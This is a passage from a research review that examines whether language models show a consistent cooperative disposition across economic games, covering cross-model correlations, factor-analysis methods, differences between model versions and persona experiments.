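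Claude with extended thinking shows the reverse pattern, giving only 32% as dictator but cooperating in 96% of prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperating adds 100 points to the two players' total, while a dictator's gift only moves points from one player to the other. Claude's choices fit a player who puts more weight on the total than on equality. If that is right, the two models differ in their preferences in a way that a single scale from selfish to generous would not capture.

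Eight rows are too few to settle the question. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.35 runs from −0.47 to 0.85, so the data fit anything from a moderate negative relationship to a very strong positive one. Removing DeepSeek-V3 alone raises the correlation to 0.62. A factor analysis would not give a valid solution either, because a single factor would need a loading of 1.14 for public goods to reproduce the three correlations, and this loading is itself a correlation, which can't exceed 1.

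The interval also depends on the eight configurations being independent, which they are not. Li and Shirado assume that the two models in each family share training data and algorithms, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

### Punishment across models

The three punishment games give a result that looks surprisingly human at first. These are the figures for the OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models:

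| Model | Ultimatum: minimum accepted, out of 100 | Second-party: punished | Third-party: punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 13% | 98% |
| o1 | 6.8 | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 7.6 | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.0 | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.9 | 79% | 100% |

Across these six models, the correlations among the punishment games are 0.30, 0.53 and 0.59. The nine correlations between a punishment game and a cooperation game range from −0.51 to 0.41 and average about −0.06. The human studies also found that punishment games correlate with each other but have little relation to giving.

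With six models, however, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant, and none of these does. The highest, between second-party and third-party punishment, falls from 0.59 to −0.03 without o1, which punishes least in both. The two correlations that involve the ultimatum game depend heavily on DeepSeek-R1, because the other five models all accept offers of about 7 to 10 points.

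GPT-4o also punishes in 98% of trials as a bystander but in only 13% as the victim, although these two behaviours go together in people. It might be treating retaliating for itself as less acceptable than defending someone else, but two prompts with different stories are not enough to tell.

### Twenty-five models and 38 games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. These include most of the games used in the human studies: the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and third-party punishment. The prompts label the options with random pairs of letters, such as J and F, and shuffle their order, which avoids the label bias that could affect Li and Shirado's results.

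Average cooperation across ten games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in strategic reasoning and in how successfully they coordinated with another player. Affonso reports a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.11 for strategic reasoning and 0.06 for coordination. The same calculation on the 25 cooperation rates gives 0.52.

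An average over ten games can't show whether the same models are the cooperative ones in each game. A model with a 50% average could cooperate half the time in every game, or always in five and never in the others. Neither the paper nor its supplement gives the correlations between games. A researcher could calculate them across all 25 models from the public data.

Affonso reports a principal components analysis of the 25 models, in which the first component accounts for 24.8% of the variance and the second for 10.1%. He considers this consistent with two dimensions, prosociality and strategic competence. But the analysis used measures such as how predictable a model's choices were, how often it made its most common choice and how much it changed at the end of a game. A model that always cooperates and one that always defects would get the same score for predictability. In a table of random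 numbers with 25 rows and five measures for each of 38 games, the largest component would account for about 8% of the variance, so the first component is clearly more than noise, but the second is only a little above that level. Neither component shows whether models that are generous in one game are generous in others.

**Trust.** Affonso describes trust as following a similar pattern to cooperation. His trust index, which runs from 0 to 1, was lowest for GPT-5 Nano (0.03) and highest for Claude Opus 4.5 (0.66). GPT-5 Nano was also the least cooperative model, and Opus 4.5 was among the most cooperative. The pattern is less clear in the averages by developer. Meta, whose only model was Llama 3.3 70B, had the highest average trust (0.59) and the lowest average cooperation (19.9%) of the seven developers. The correlation between the developers' averages for trust and cooperation is about 0.1,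 but without Meta it would be about 0.8. A correlation across all 25 models could differ from both.

**Bargaining.** In some of the games, players claim a share of a fixed sum. Affonso concludes that cooperativeness and aggressive bargaining are separate, because models playing each other demanded 32–51% regardless of how much they cooperated. But the question seems open. Those matches didn't include the four models with cooperation rates of around 70%, all from Anthropic. He also reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32–41% in one of the bargaining games and that OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which points towards a relationship.

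#### The effect of the opponents

The experiment has two parts, and they are not fully comparable. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies, with five trials for each combination. The nine most advanced models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial each. One fixed strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Others always cooperate, always defect or choose at random. The reported trial counts are also inconsistent, with 51,906 overall but about 54,560 for the first part alone.

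The choice of opponents matters because most games were repeated and most models respond to what the other player does. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent had defected. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, the figures were 68.5% and 5.1%. But Opus's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, and Haiku's in only 50%. Ignoring first rounds, these figures imply that Opus cooperated about 68% of the time and Haiku about 37%. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's, and Haiku had responded to them at the same rates as before, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time. The difference in opponents' behavior could therefore account for nearly half of the gap between the two models.

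This adjustment may go too far, because strategies such as tit-for-tat cooperate more with a player who has cooperated with them, so Opus itself caused some of the cooperation it met. Either way, a model's cooperation rate in a repeated game depends on its partners as well as on the model. Li and Shirado found the same dependence in groups of four that played ten rounds of the public goods game. When a group included both GPT-4o and o1, GPT-4o cooperated less over time and o1 cooperated more, and the difference between them shrank.

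#### The last round

Repetition also changes how to interpret cooperation. In a ten-round game, cooperating early can benefit a player because it encourages the other player to cooperate later. This reason disappears in the last round, and the prompts in Affonso's study include the number of rounds.

| Model | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 32% |
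| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 0.5% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro have overall cooperation rates of 54% and 56%, which would put both among the more generous models, but their last-round rates are almost the same as GPT-5 Nano's. A cooperation factor built from overall rates would count what may be a profitable strategy as generosity.

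Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in most last rounds. Affonso suggests that this model may value cooperation for its own sake, but he can't rule out the simpler explanation that it doesn't apply the reasoning that favors defection at the end. One-shot games would be easier to interpret.

### Whether the common dimension is selfish calculation

Defecting earns more in both the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, but recognizing this takes a little reasoning. Models that work this out and act on it will defect in both games, and models that don't may cooperate in both. A cooperation factor across models might therefore measure how readily they calculate the selfish choice rather than how generous they are.

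Li and Shirado's results are good initial evidence for this explanation. In all four families, the reasoning model gave less than the non-reasoning model in all three cooperation games, although some of the differences were only a few points. When they asked GPT-4o to write out fifteen reasoning steps before deciding, its contribution rate in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut the rate by 57.7%. Since only the instructions changed, differences in training can't explain these drops.

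In one five-step reasoning example that Li and Shirado describe, the last step is to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The prompt never asked for self-interest; GPT-4o introduced it as part of careful reasoning. The fall in cooperation may therefore reflect a change of goal as well as a better understanding of the game.

A rough check on their eight configurations is to subtract the reasoning models' average from each reasoning model's score, and likewise for the non-reasoning models, which removes the overall effect of reasoning. The correlation between the prisoner's dilemma and public goods remains 0.99, but the correlations of dictator giving with these two games fall from 0.35 and 0.46 to about −0.11 and −0.05. Dictator giving was therefore correlated with the other two games entirely because of the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. The prisoner's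 dilemma and public goods remain correlated because Claude cooperates even with extended thinking and DeepSeek-V3 usually defects without it.

#### Where selfish calculation fails

A player who only wants points should also keep everything in the dictator game, and working that out takes almost no reasoning. All eight configurations gave at least 28% on average. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, yet it gave 28% as dictator, with very little variation between trials. This is close to the average human gift, so it could be a memorized figure. The o1 model gave nothing in 16% of trials, and its average and spread match giving exactly half in all the others.

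Punishing in a one-shot game is also unprofitable. DeepSeek-R1 punished in 79% of second-party trials and in all third-party trials, and it had the highest minimum acceptable offer of the models above, so it isn't consistently maximising its own points. A preference for one label doesn't explain these choices, since the model always chose "Option B" in the two cooperation games with options and mostly "Option A" in the punishment games.

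The effect of reasoning on punishment also varied by model family. The OpenAI and Google reasoning models punished less than their non-reasoning counterparts in all three games. The DeepSeek and Anthropic reasoning models punished less in the second-party game but more in the other two. If reasoning made models calculate selfishly, all four families would be expected to punish less in every game.

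Affonso compared three pairs of models, each with one reasoning and one non-reasoning version. The reasoning versions scored higher on strategic games in all three pairs, but they did not consistently cooperate less. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without reasoning and 39.3% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 (36.6% against 31.0%). Better strategic reasoning had little visible effect on cooperation, though in repeated games a good strategist may have a reason to cooperate.

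#### When models can reward and punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* used a different kind of public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round they chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that didn't. Each player had 20 tokens to contribute or keep. The four models without special training for reasoning contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average and almost never free-rode. OpenAI's reasoning models contributed 5.4 to 12.6.

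However, one of those reasoning models, o3-mini, contributed more when it was set to reason more. OpenAI lets users choose how much the model reasons, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The increase from medium to high is uncertain because the high setting is a single run, in which most contributions were large but about 30% were very small. Still, contributions would have fallen across the settings if reasoning simply made models selfish.

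The paper also classified the reasons models gave for their choices. Models whose groups became more cooperative were 63 percentage points more likely to argue for cooperation than models whose groups collapsed. This fits a difference in generosity, but a model's stated reason may not be the cause of its choice. Llama 3.3, the most generous model in the experiment, explains a full contribution as the way to increase the project's earnings and "by extension, my own payoff". But in a group of seven, a player gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, so contributing directly lowers its own payoff. Llama also mentions that a large contribution might earn it rewards, so its choice may reflect a mistake about the payoff or a strategy for earning rewards, rather than generosity alone.

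#### When the goal is to earn points

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on calculation alone in *CoopEval*, because they told every model to maximise its own points. They tested six model configurations in the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a version of the trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by slightly undercutting each other's price. In one-shot play, the newer models nearly always defected, including Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched off and Qwen3-30B, neither of which used extended reasoning. Newer models can evidently find the selfish choice without extended reasoning, at least when told to maximise their own points.

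The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about 20% of the time in the public goods game. A table of these results would show a strong cooperation factor separating GPT-4o from the other models. However, in some of its explanations, GPT-4o recognised that one action was better but still submitted a random mixture to "stay unpredictable". Its high score may therefore reflect poor play more than concern for the other player.

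Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules so that a self-interested player could do well by cooperating. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the average payoff rose from 0.07 in the one-shot games to 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, and to 0.80 when they could sign contracts to pay each other for particular actions. Under the new rules, the reason models gave most often was their own payoff. Newer models can evidently cooperate a great deal without any generosity, which is another reason to be careful with overall rates from repeated games.

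Selfish calculation probably explains part of the difference between models in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. It does not explain dictator giving, DeepSeek-R1's punishments or the small effect of reasoning in Affonso's repeated games. A study could separate selfish calculation from generosity by including games in which the selfish choice is also the kind one, as Bin Tareaf did when he changed the payoffs. A model that calculates selfishly would cooperate there and defect in the standard version, while a generous model would cooperate in both. One could also use Affonso's public data to check whether behavior still correlates across games among models with similar strategic scores.

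### The same model in different studies

A cooperative disposition should also survive a change of experimenter. Several models appear in more than one of these studies, and their results often disagree:

| Model | Li and Shirado: prisoner's dilemma, public goods | Affonso: ten games | *Corrupted by Reasoning*: share contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96%, 100% | 8% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3%, 23% | 31% | 72% |
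| DeepSeek-R1 | 0%, 0% | 37% | – |
| GPT-4o | 95%, 96% | – | 69% |
| GPT-4o Mini | – | 50% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 20% | 94% |

Three models appear in both of the first two columns, in exactly the opposite order. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in nearly every trial in one study but was the third least cooperative of 25 models in the other. Llama 3.3 70B contributed more than any other model in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, and slightly more than the people in the experiment on which that study based its game. But it comes 21st in Affonso's ranking.

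Some disagreement is unsurprising because the games differ, and even people's choices depend a good deal on the game. A complete reversal is harder to explain if the models have stable dispositions. Repetition doesn't explain Gemini's result, since it cooperated in only 13% of first rounds, before its opponent had acted. The wording may matter more. Li and Shirado describe the cooperative choice as giving points to a partner and always call it Option A, while Affonso's prompts label the choices with neutral letters and list their payoffs. Gemini might be responding to the word "give", the label or how the payoffs are presented, and nobody has varied these separately for this model.

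Instructions and repetition can matter just as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 69% of the time in Affonso's games, and Gemini 3 Flash 57%. Both nearly always defected in the one-shot games of Tewolde and colleagues, where they were told to maximise their own points. This is less worrying than the reversal, since a generous person would also play differently if told to maximise points. But it does mean that a score describes a model only under the instructions it was given.

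These disagreements are a more basic problem for a factor analysis than the small number of models. A researcher who used the same style of prompt for every game could find strong correlations between games only because each model responds to that style in its own way. Running each game in several styles would show whether the same models stay cooperative when the style changes.

### From one model version to the next

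A model's weights stay fixed, so the nearest equivalent of the human retest is a comparison between successive versions of the same product. Affonso's results make this possible without mixing small models with large ones, or models that faced different sets of opponents:

| Product line | Cooperation rate, oldest version first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini (GPT-4o, 4.1, 5) | 50%, 39%, 6% |
| OpenAI Nano (GPT-4.1, 5) | 15%, 2% |
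| OpenAI full size (GPT-4.1, 5.3, 5.4) | 54%, 23%, 48% |
| Gemini Flash (2.0, 2.5, 3) | 8%, 29%, 57% |
| Gemini Pro (3, 3.1) | 56%, 36% |
| Claude Sonnet (4.5, 4.6) | 69%, 71% |
| Claude Opus (4.5, 4.6) | 70%, 72% |

Across versions, OpenAI's small models became less cooperative and Google's Flash models became more cooperative, which reversed their ranking. Neither trend holds for the whole company, since GPT-5.4 regained most of the cooperation that GPT-5.3 had lost and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro. Cooperation stayed the same only in the two Claude lines, each of which includes just two versions.

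In Affonso's figures, defection rises from roughly 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 94% with GPT-5 Mini, and cooperation falls to about an eighth of GPT-4o Mini's rate. That change is large enough to matter to anyone relying on the older model's behaviour, but it doesn't support his warning that a business upgrading from one to the other would get a model that defects 33 times more often. The 33-fold difference is in cooperation, between GPT-4o Mini and the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

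He also calls the developer the main predictor of how much a model cooperates. Grouping the 25 models by developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in their cooperation rates. Random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average, so knowing the developer improves prediction only modestly. Anthropic's four advanced models cooperate at similar rates, from 69% to 72%, but its two Haiku models are about 30 points lower. OpenAI's eight models are spread across most of the range from 1.5% to 54%.

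A new version is a different model with different weights, so differences between versions don't show that any individual model is unstable. Studies therefore have to specify the exact version rather than treat "GPT" or "Gemini" as the unit of analysis. The newest models in these comparisons are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neighbouring versions differ so much that results for these models are a poor guide to later ones.

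## Factor studies of other behaviour in language models

Li and Shirado's eight configurations are too few for a factor analysis of cooperation, and Affonso's 25 models come from only seven developers. Researchers who study other behaviour also have too few independent models, and some have found ways to account for this.

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open-weight models written versions of 13 psychological tasks, such as repeating lists of digits. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, analysed records of models working as agents, carrying out many-step jobs such as fixing software. The other relevant studies are Contreras's, which gave questionnaires to 25 models, and *Machine individuality*, which used word ratings. None of these studies measures cooperation, but they show how much the choice of rows can affect a factor.

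### Counting independent models

Suppose one developer has released ten versions of a generous model and another has released ten versions of a stingy one. A table of these models has 20 rows, but nearly all the variation is between the two developers, so the rows amount to little more than two data points, which a single factor always fits perfectly. More versions from the same developers would make the factor look better supported without adding independent evidence.

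Hou and colleagues analysed a table with one row for each of 54 models and one score per task. The models answered once at temperature 0, so the table contains no differences between runs. The researchers also grouped the models into 23 families and repeated the analysis on the family averages. Parallel analysis, which discards any dimension no larger than those found in shuffled data, kept two dimensions for the models and two for the families.

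They also resampled whole families 2,000 times, each time drawing 23 families at random with repeats allowed, keeping all the members of each, and fitting the factors again. The loadings on the second factor had a median similarity of 0.94 to the original ones, where 1 means the same pattern, but the 95% interval ran from 0.42 to almost 1. The number of dimensions was the same whether the rows were models or families, but the content of the second dimension depended on which families were in the sample.

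Contreras tested for effects of shared ancestry by repeating the analysis without one developer at a time. The rows are the weighted runs, and the 25 models came from 17 developers. In 13 of the 17 repeat analyses, all five factors kept a similarity of at least 0.90. This is only limited reassurance, because 13 of the developers had contributed just one model each. Leaving out a developer with three or four models had a larger effect. The lowest similarity was 0.84 without Google, 0.81 without Anthropic and 0.61 (for verbosity) without OpenAI.

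Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 records and analysed a balanced sample of 27,803. They averaged each measure over all of a model's records before the factor analysis, so each row is a model. They report 80 models, but their table of scores lists 78. These 78 come from 11 developers, including 18 from OpenAI and 14 from Anthropic. To test stability, they left out one type of task at a time, but they never left out a developer.

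The developer accounts for about 52% of the variance between models on a factor labelled "planful" (calculated from the published scores), compared with the 13% expected from random groups of the same sizes. Of the 18 OpenAI models, 15 score below average on this factor. Planfulness may still differ between models from the same developer, but nobody has checked whether the factor appears when the OpenAI models are excluded.

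The table also happens to provide a test of reliability, because it lists Claude Opus 4.5 twice, under a general name and a dated one. These are presumably the same model in different sets of records. Its two scores differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations on five factors. On the sixth, which measures negations and words such as "always", they differ by 3 standard deviations, so that factor seems to depend heavily on where the records came from.

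| Study | What a row was | Models behind the rows | Treatment of shared ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | One model | 54, from 23 families | Family averages, resampled families, predictions for left-out families |
| Contreras | One run of one model, weighted | 25, from 17 developers | Each developer left out in turn |
| Zhao and colleagues | One model, averaged over its records | 78 listed, from 11 developers | None |
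| *Machine individuality* | One rating of one word (no factor analysis) | 10, from 8 developers | None |

### Size, release date and overlapping measures

The main dimension in Hou and colleagues' data accounts for 39% of the variance and correlates at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. Larger models tend to do better on many of the tasks. After the researchers removed the effect of size, the main dimension accounted for 27% of the variance, and parallel analysis still kept two dimensions.

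Zhao and colleagues found two functional factors, based on what agents do, and four linguistic factors, based on the words they use. The functional factors are planful (stating what comes next at almost every step) and deliberate (analysing each result before acting). The linguistic factors are talkative (writing in full sentences), responsible (using words such as "we", "please" and "thanks"), energetic (narrating the work with remarks such as "let me check") and absolutist (using negations and words such as "always").

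Several of these factors partly measure a model's age. Release date correlates at −0.68 with the responsible factor, −0.53 with the energetic factor and 0.42 with the planful factor. A cooperation factor across models could likewise reflect size or age. Reasoning explains part of the difference in Li and Shirado's games, and reasoning models tend to be newer.

The researchers' selection of measures also favoured stable factors. They started with 318 measures and kept the 79 that were consistent within a task, had an average correlation of at least 0.3 across tasks and distinguished between models. This is a reasonable way to find behaviour that characterises a model, but a researcher who applied the same rule to economic games would drop the games that didn't correlate with the others and then find a factor in the rest.

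Many of the functional measures overlap as well. They include the share of an agent's behaviour that counts as planning, how often planning follows reasoning, and how often planning follows planning. A model that plans at nearly every step will score high on all three, so it is not very surprising that two factors account for 78% of the variance in the functional measures. A study of cooperation would have the same problem if it used a model's overall cooperation rate, its first-round rate and its rate after a partner cooperates as three separate variables.

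Another weakness is that the functional measures rely on a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to label which steps involved planning or reasoning. In a check of 56 steps, its agreement with a human was 0.30 overall and 0.22 for planning, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging over thousands of steps removes random errors, but it would not correct any tendency to confuse one developer's writing style with planning.

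### Whether human groupings carry over

Psychologists use digit span (repeating a list of digits) and n-back (noticing when a letter matches the letter two or three places earlier) as tests of working memory. Hou and colleagues found that scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.32 among 345 people and 0.08 among the 54 models. The models' scores were highly reliable, so noise doesn't explain the low correlation. But even if all 54 models were independent, the 95% interval around 0.08 would run from about −0.20 to 0.34, which includes the human value.

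Digit span and the Stroop task, in which the player names a colour while ignoring a conflicting word, show the opposite pattern. Their correlation was 0.06 in people and 0.44 in models, a statistically reliable difference. Model size is a likely reason, since larger models tend to do better on both. Cooperation and punishment might likewise correlate across models because both depend on understanding the payoffs.

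To compare whole patterns, the researchers took the average correlation between tasks in the same group and subtracted the average correlation between tasks in different groups. With five tasks, the result was 0.16 for people and −0.02 for models. The interval for the difference between people and models runs from −0.10 to 0.37, so there may be no difference. In another comparison, based on three memory tasks, whether people and models clearly differed depended on how the researchers scored one task.

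This calculation would suit the cooperative phenotype well. A researcher would average the correlations among the cooperation games and among the punishment games, then subtract the average correlation between the two sets. In the 2014 human data, the result would be about 0.35 if cooperation and punishment were unrelated. With a few dozen models, this single number is easier to estimate than a full set of loadings.

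Hou and colleagues also tested whether the human groupings of tasks helped predict scores. They left out one family, fitted a general dimension to the others and used it to predict that family's score on each task from its scores on the other twelve. Adding the family's average on the other tasks in the same group, such as the other memory tests, reduced the prediction error by 3%, with an interval from −6% to 6%. Of all 600,600 ways of sorting the tasks into groups of the same sizes, 15% did at least as well.

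A weak result could mean the test wasn't sensitive enough, so the researchers simulated models whose tasks group together as strongly as people's do. In 97 of 100 simulations, the correct grouping was among the best 5%. The real models are therefore unlikely to show grouping as strong as people's, at least on these written tasks. But no people took the written versions, so the change of format could account for some of the difference.

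### Stable factors that don't predict behaviour

Contreras's questionnaire study produced five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. When the runs were split in half, correlations between the models' scores in the two halves were at least 0.96. By this measure the models were more consistent than people usually are.

Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate 300 of them on the same five qualities. The correlation between a model's description of itself and people's ratings of it averaged only 0.09. It was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but the interval included zero. For guardedness, meaning caution and readiness to refuse, it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. People's ratings had an average correlation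 of 0.51 with separate ratings by language models, so they weren't just noise.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap in agents. Models that scored as extraverted on a self-report personality questionnaire were not noticeably more energetic in their work (a correlation of 0.07). A generosity questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for games in which a generous player has to give something up.

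The models' rankings also differed between Contreras's two questionnaire formats. One asked models to agree or disagree with statements, and the other described situations and asked them to choose a response. Both formats covered the same 12 topics, but the average correlation between their rankings was −0.07. A similar effect of format may explain Gemini 2.0 Flash's reversal between Li and Shirado's games and Affonso's.

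Whether two factors appear separate can depend on how their correlation is calculated. In Contreras's factor analysis, guardedness and deference were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.09. When Contreras instead scored each model by averaging the items in each factor, the correlation was −0.64. A study that claims punishment is separate from cooperation should report the correlation calculated both ways.

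### Splitting game choices into four parts

*Machine individuality* takes a different approach, which starts from individual answers instead of correlations. Its ten models used 14 scales, such as how positive or how masculine a word is, and repeated each rating five times. The split of the variance rests on the formula

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

where $y_{ijk}$ is the rating that model $j$ gives to word $i$ on repetition $k$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The other terms are deviations from that average: the models' consensus about the word ($\tau_i$), the model's bias towards high or low ratings in general ($\beta_j$), its idiosyncratic reaction to that word ($\iota_{ij}$) and noise between repetitions ($\varepsilon_{ijk}$).

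Consensus accounted for 32% of the variance and idiosyncrasy for 17%, which leaves about half for bias and noise together. Idiosyncrasy ranged from 5% for how positive a word is to 34% for how masculine or feminine it is. To check that the idiosyncrasy was real, the researchers simulated data without any and fitted the same formula. The share wrongly attributed to idiosyncrasy was always below 0.04%.

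For economic games, $i$ would be a game instead of a word. Consensus would be how much models generally give in that game, and idiosyncrasy would be how much more or less a particular model gives there than its overall level predicts. The bias $\beta_j$ would become the quantity of interest, because a model that gives more than others in every game has a high $\beta_j$.

In Li and Shirado's experiments, GPT-4o gave 50% in the dictator game and 96% in the public goods game, while DeepSeek-V3 gave 49% and 23%. The average of these four figures is 54.5%. The dictator game average is 5 points below that, and GPT-4o's average is 18.5 points above it, so we would expect GPT-4o to give 68% in the dictator game (54.5 − 5 + 18.5). It gave 50%, so its idiosyncrasy in that game is −18 points, almost equal in size to its general tendency of +18.5 points.

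The formula also has a direct connection to factor analysis. A model's scores in two different games have only $\beta_j$ in common, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_{gj}, y_{hj}) = \sigma^2_\beta$$

for any two games $g$ and $h$. The variance of the general tendency is therefore the average covariance between games. If every game is first put on the same scale, with a standard deviation of 1 across models, the general tendency's share of the differences between models within a game is simply the average correlation.

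For Li and Shirado's eight configurations, that share is 60% with all three cooperation games. It falls to 46% without the prisoner's dilemma, which nearly duplicates the public goods game. Without the rescaling, the two shares are 56% and 17%, because dictator gifts varied much less than contributions. Near-duplicate games can therefore inflate the general tendency, as they can inflate a factor.

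The equation assumes that every pair of games has the same covariance, so it cannot represent a separate punishment factor. A researcher could instead estimate one general tendency from the cooperation games and another from the punishment games, then check whether the two are correlated across models.

Two further terms would make the formula more useful for games. The first would capture how each model reacts to a style of prompt, so that a preference for "Option A" or for the word "give" would not count as generosity. Zhao and colleagues made a related adjustment by removing the average effects of the task and of the software through which an agent works. The second would split the general tendency into a part shared by models from the same developer and a part specific to each model.

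The word study has millions of ratings, but it estimates the variance of the general tendency from only ten models. With ten values, the 95% interval for a variance runs from about half the estimate to more than three times it.

### Designing a study of cooperation

A study of cooperation could use one exact model version per row, averaged over many separate runs and several styles of prompt. The researcher should choose the games before seeing which ones correlate, and should have people play the same written versions. The labels on the options should also vary, because a model may favour a label regardless of what it stands for. In Hou and colleagues' wagering task, models could bet one or two sweets on each answer, and 37 of the 54 always made the same bet. When the researchers later labelled the bets A and B and swapped the labels, 30 of the 51 retested models chose the same letter at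 least 90% of the time.

The best test of a general tendency would be to predict the behaviour of a model family left out of the analysis. If models from other developers that give more in the dictator game also contribute more to a public good, the same should be true of models in the omitted family. The prediction should be more accurate than one based only on size, release date and whether the model reasons before answering.

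Stable factors for memory, verbosity or planning can't replace this test, because a factor summarises only the behaviour included in the analysis, and none of the four studies asked a model to give something up for someone else. The nearest measure is Zhao and colleagues' responsible factor, which includes polite and helpful language. DeepSeek-R1 scores somewhat higher on it than Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.48 against 0.06). But which of the two models is more cooperative differs between Li and Shirado's games and Affonso's, so this pair doesn't show whether polite models give more or less.

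The number of developers also limits which correlations any comparison of existing models can detect. With 23 family averages, a correlation has to exceed about 0.41 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation between two games were 0.25, as the human studies suggest, the comparison would detect it only about one time in five, however many versions each developer had released. Researchers can get more data points by using personas or further training to make models behave differently.

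## Instances given different personas

When instances of a single model get different personas, their choices can correlate across games, because the researcher can paste the same persona description into a separate conversation for each game. The correlation then describes how the model portrays philanthropists, misers and other characters, and that portrayal could be accurate, exaggerated or wrong.

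### Altruistic, cooperative, competitive and selfish characters

*The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2024), first released in 2023, reports an early persona experiment on three versions of GPT-3.5. Phelps and Russell wrote three descriptions for each of four kinds of character: altruistic, cooperative, competitive and selfish. One selfish character was a shrewd businessperson who exploits opportunities for profit. Three control prompts included none of these characters. The researchers combined each of the 15 prompts with 30 random variations in presentation, such as the names and order of the options, to make 450 "participants". Each participant played a one-shot dictator game and several six-round prisoner's dilemmas against simple programs, such as one that always defects.

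| Group | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation, 0 to 1 | Dictator game: generosity, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Cooperative | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Selfish | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 0.34 | 0.03 |

The groups come in the same order in both games, and the correlation between the two columns is 0.95. This is much higher than any correlation in the human studies, but it is between averages of thousands of games, and individual games varied widely within each group. If the group were the only thing connecting a participant's two games, the correlation between single games would be about 0.18 (calculated from the averages and standard deviations that Phelps and Russell report). The human correlations of around 0.25 come mostly from single decisions, so 0.18 is the fairer comparison. It is probably a little low, because the four types of partner and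 three versions of GPT-3.5 add variation unrelated to the characters.

The same data can therefore make personas look much more consistent than people or slightly less consistent. A study that reports only group averages will always support the first conclusion.

The prompts also encouraged consistency by telling the model in both games to make decisions that fit its role, which researchers don't normally ask of human participants. GPT-3.5 still didn't apply the descriptions mechanically. Selfish characters cooperated in 41% of prisoner's dilemma rounds but gave almost nothing as dictators, which makes sense because only in the repeated game can helping the other player increase one's own earnings.

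### Selfish and unselfish players in the trust game

A later study allows a rough comparison with people. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (which Google later renamed Gemini) to play the trust game as a selfish or an unselfish player. They collected the answers between November 2023 and January 2024, so all three systems are old.

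The human data came from an earlier experiment with 82 women, who had also played a dictator game with 50 units of money. Ou and colleagues classed those who gave less than 5 units as selfish and those who gave at least 15 as unselfish. Each group contained about 30% of the women. For people, then, the comparison shows how giving in one game relates to trusting and returning in another. These are the results for a single round of the trust game, with some figures calculated from the percentage differences in the paper:

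| Player | Sent: selfish, unselfish | Returned: selfish, unselfish |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49%, 66% | 18%, 20% |
| Bard | 49%, 66% | 17%, 37% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 23%, 73% | 7%, 50% |
| Claude | 20%, 87% | 0%, 38% |

Bard's senders match the people almost exactly. In the other two chatbots, the difference between selfish and unselfish senders is three or four times as large as it is in people. For returning, the difference is too large in all three chatbots, at 20 to 43 percentage points between the personas compared with 2 between the two groups of people.

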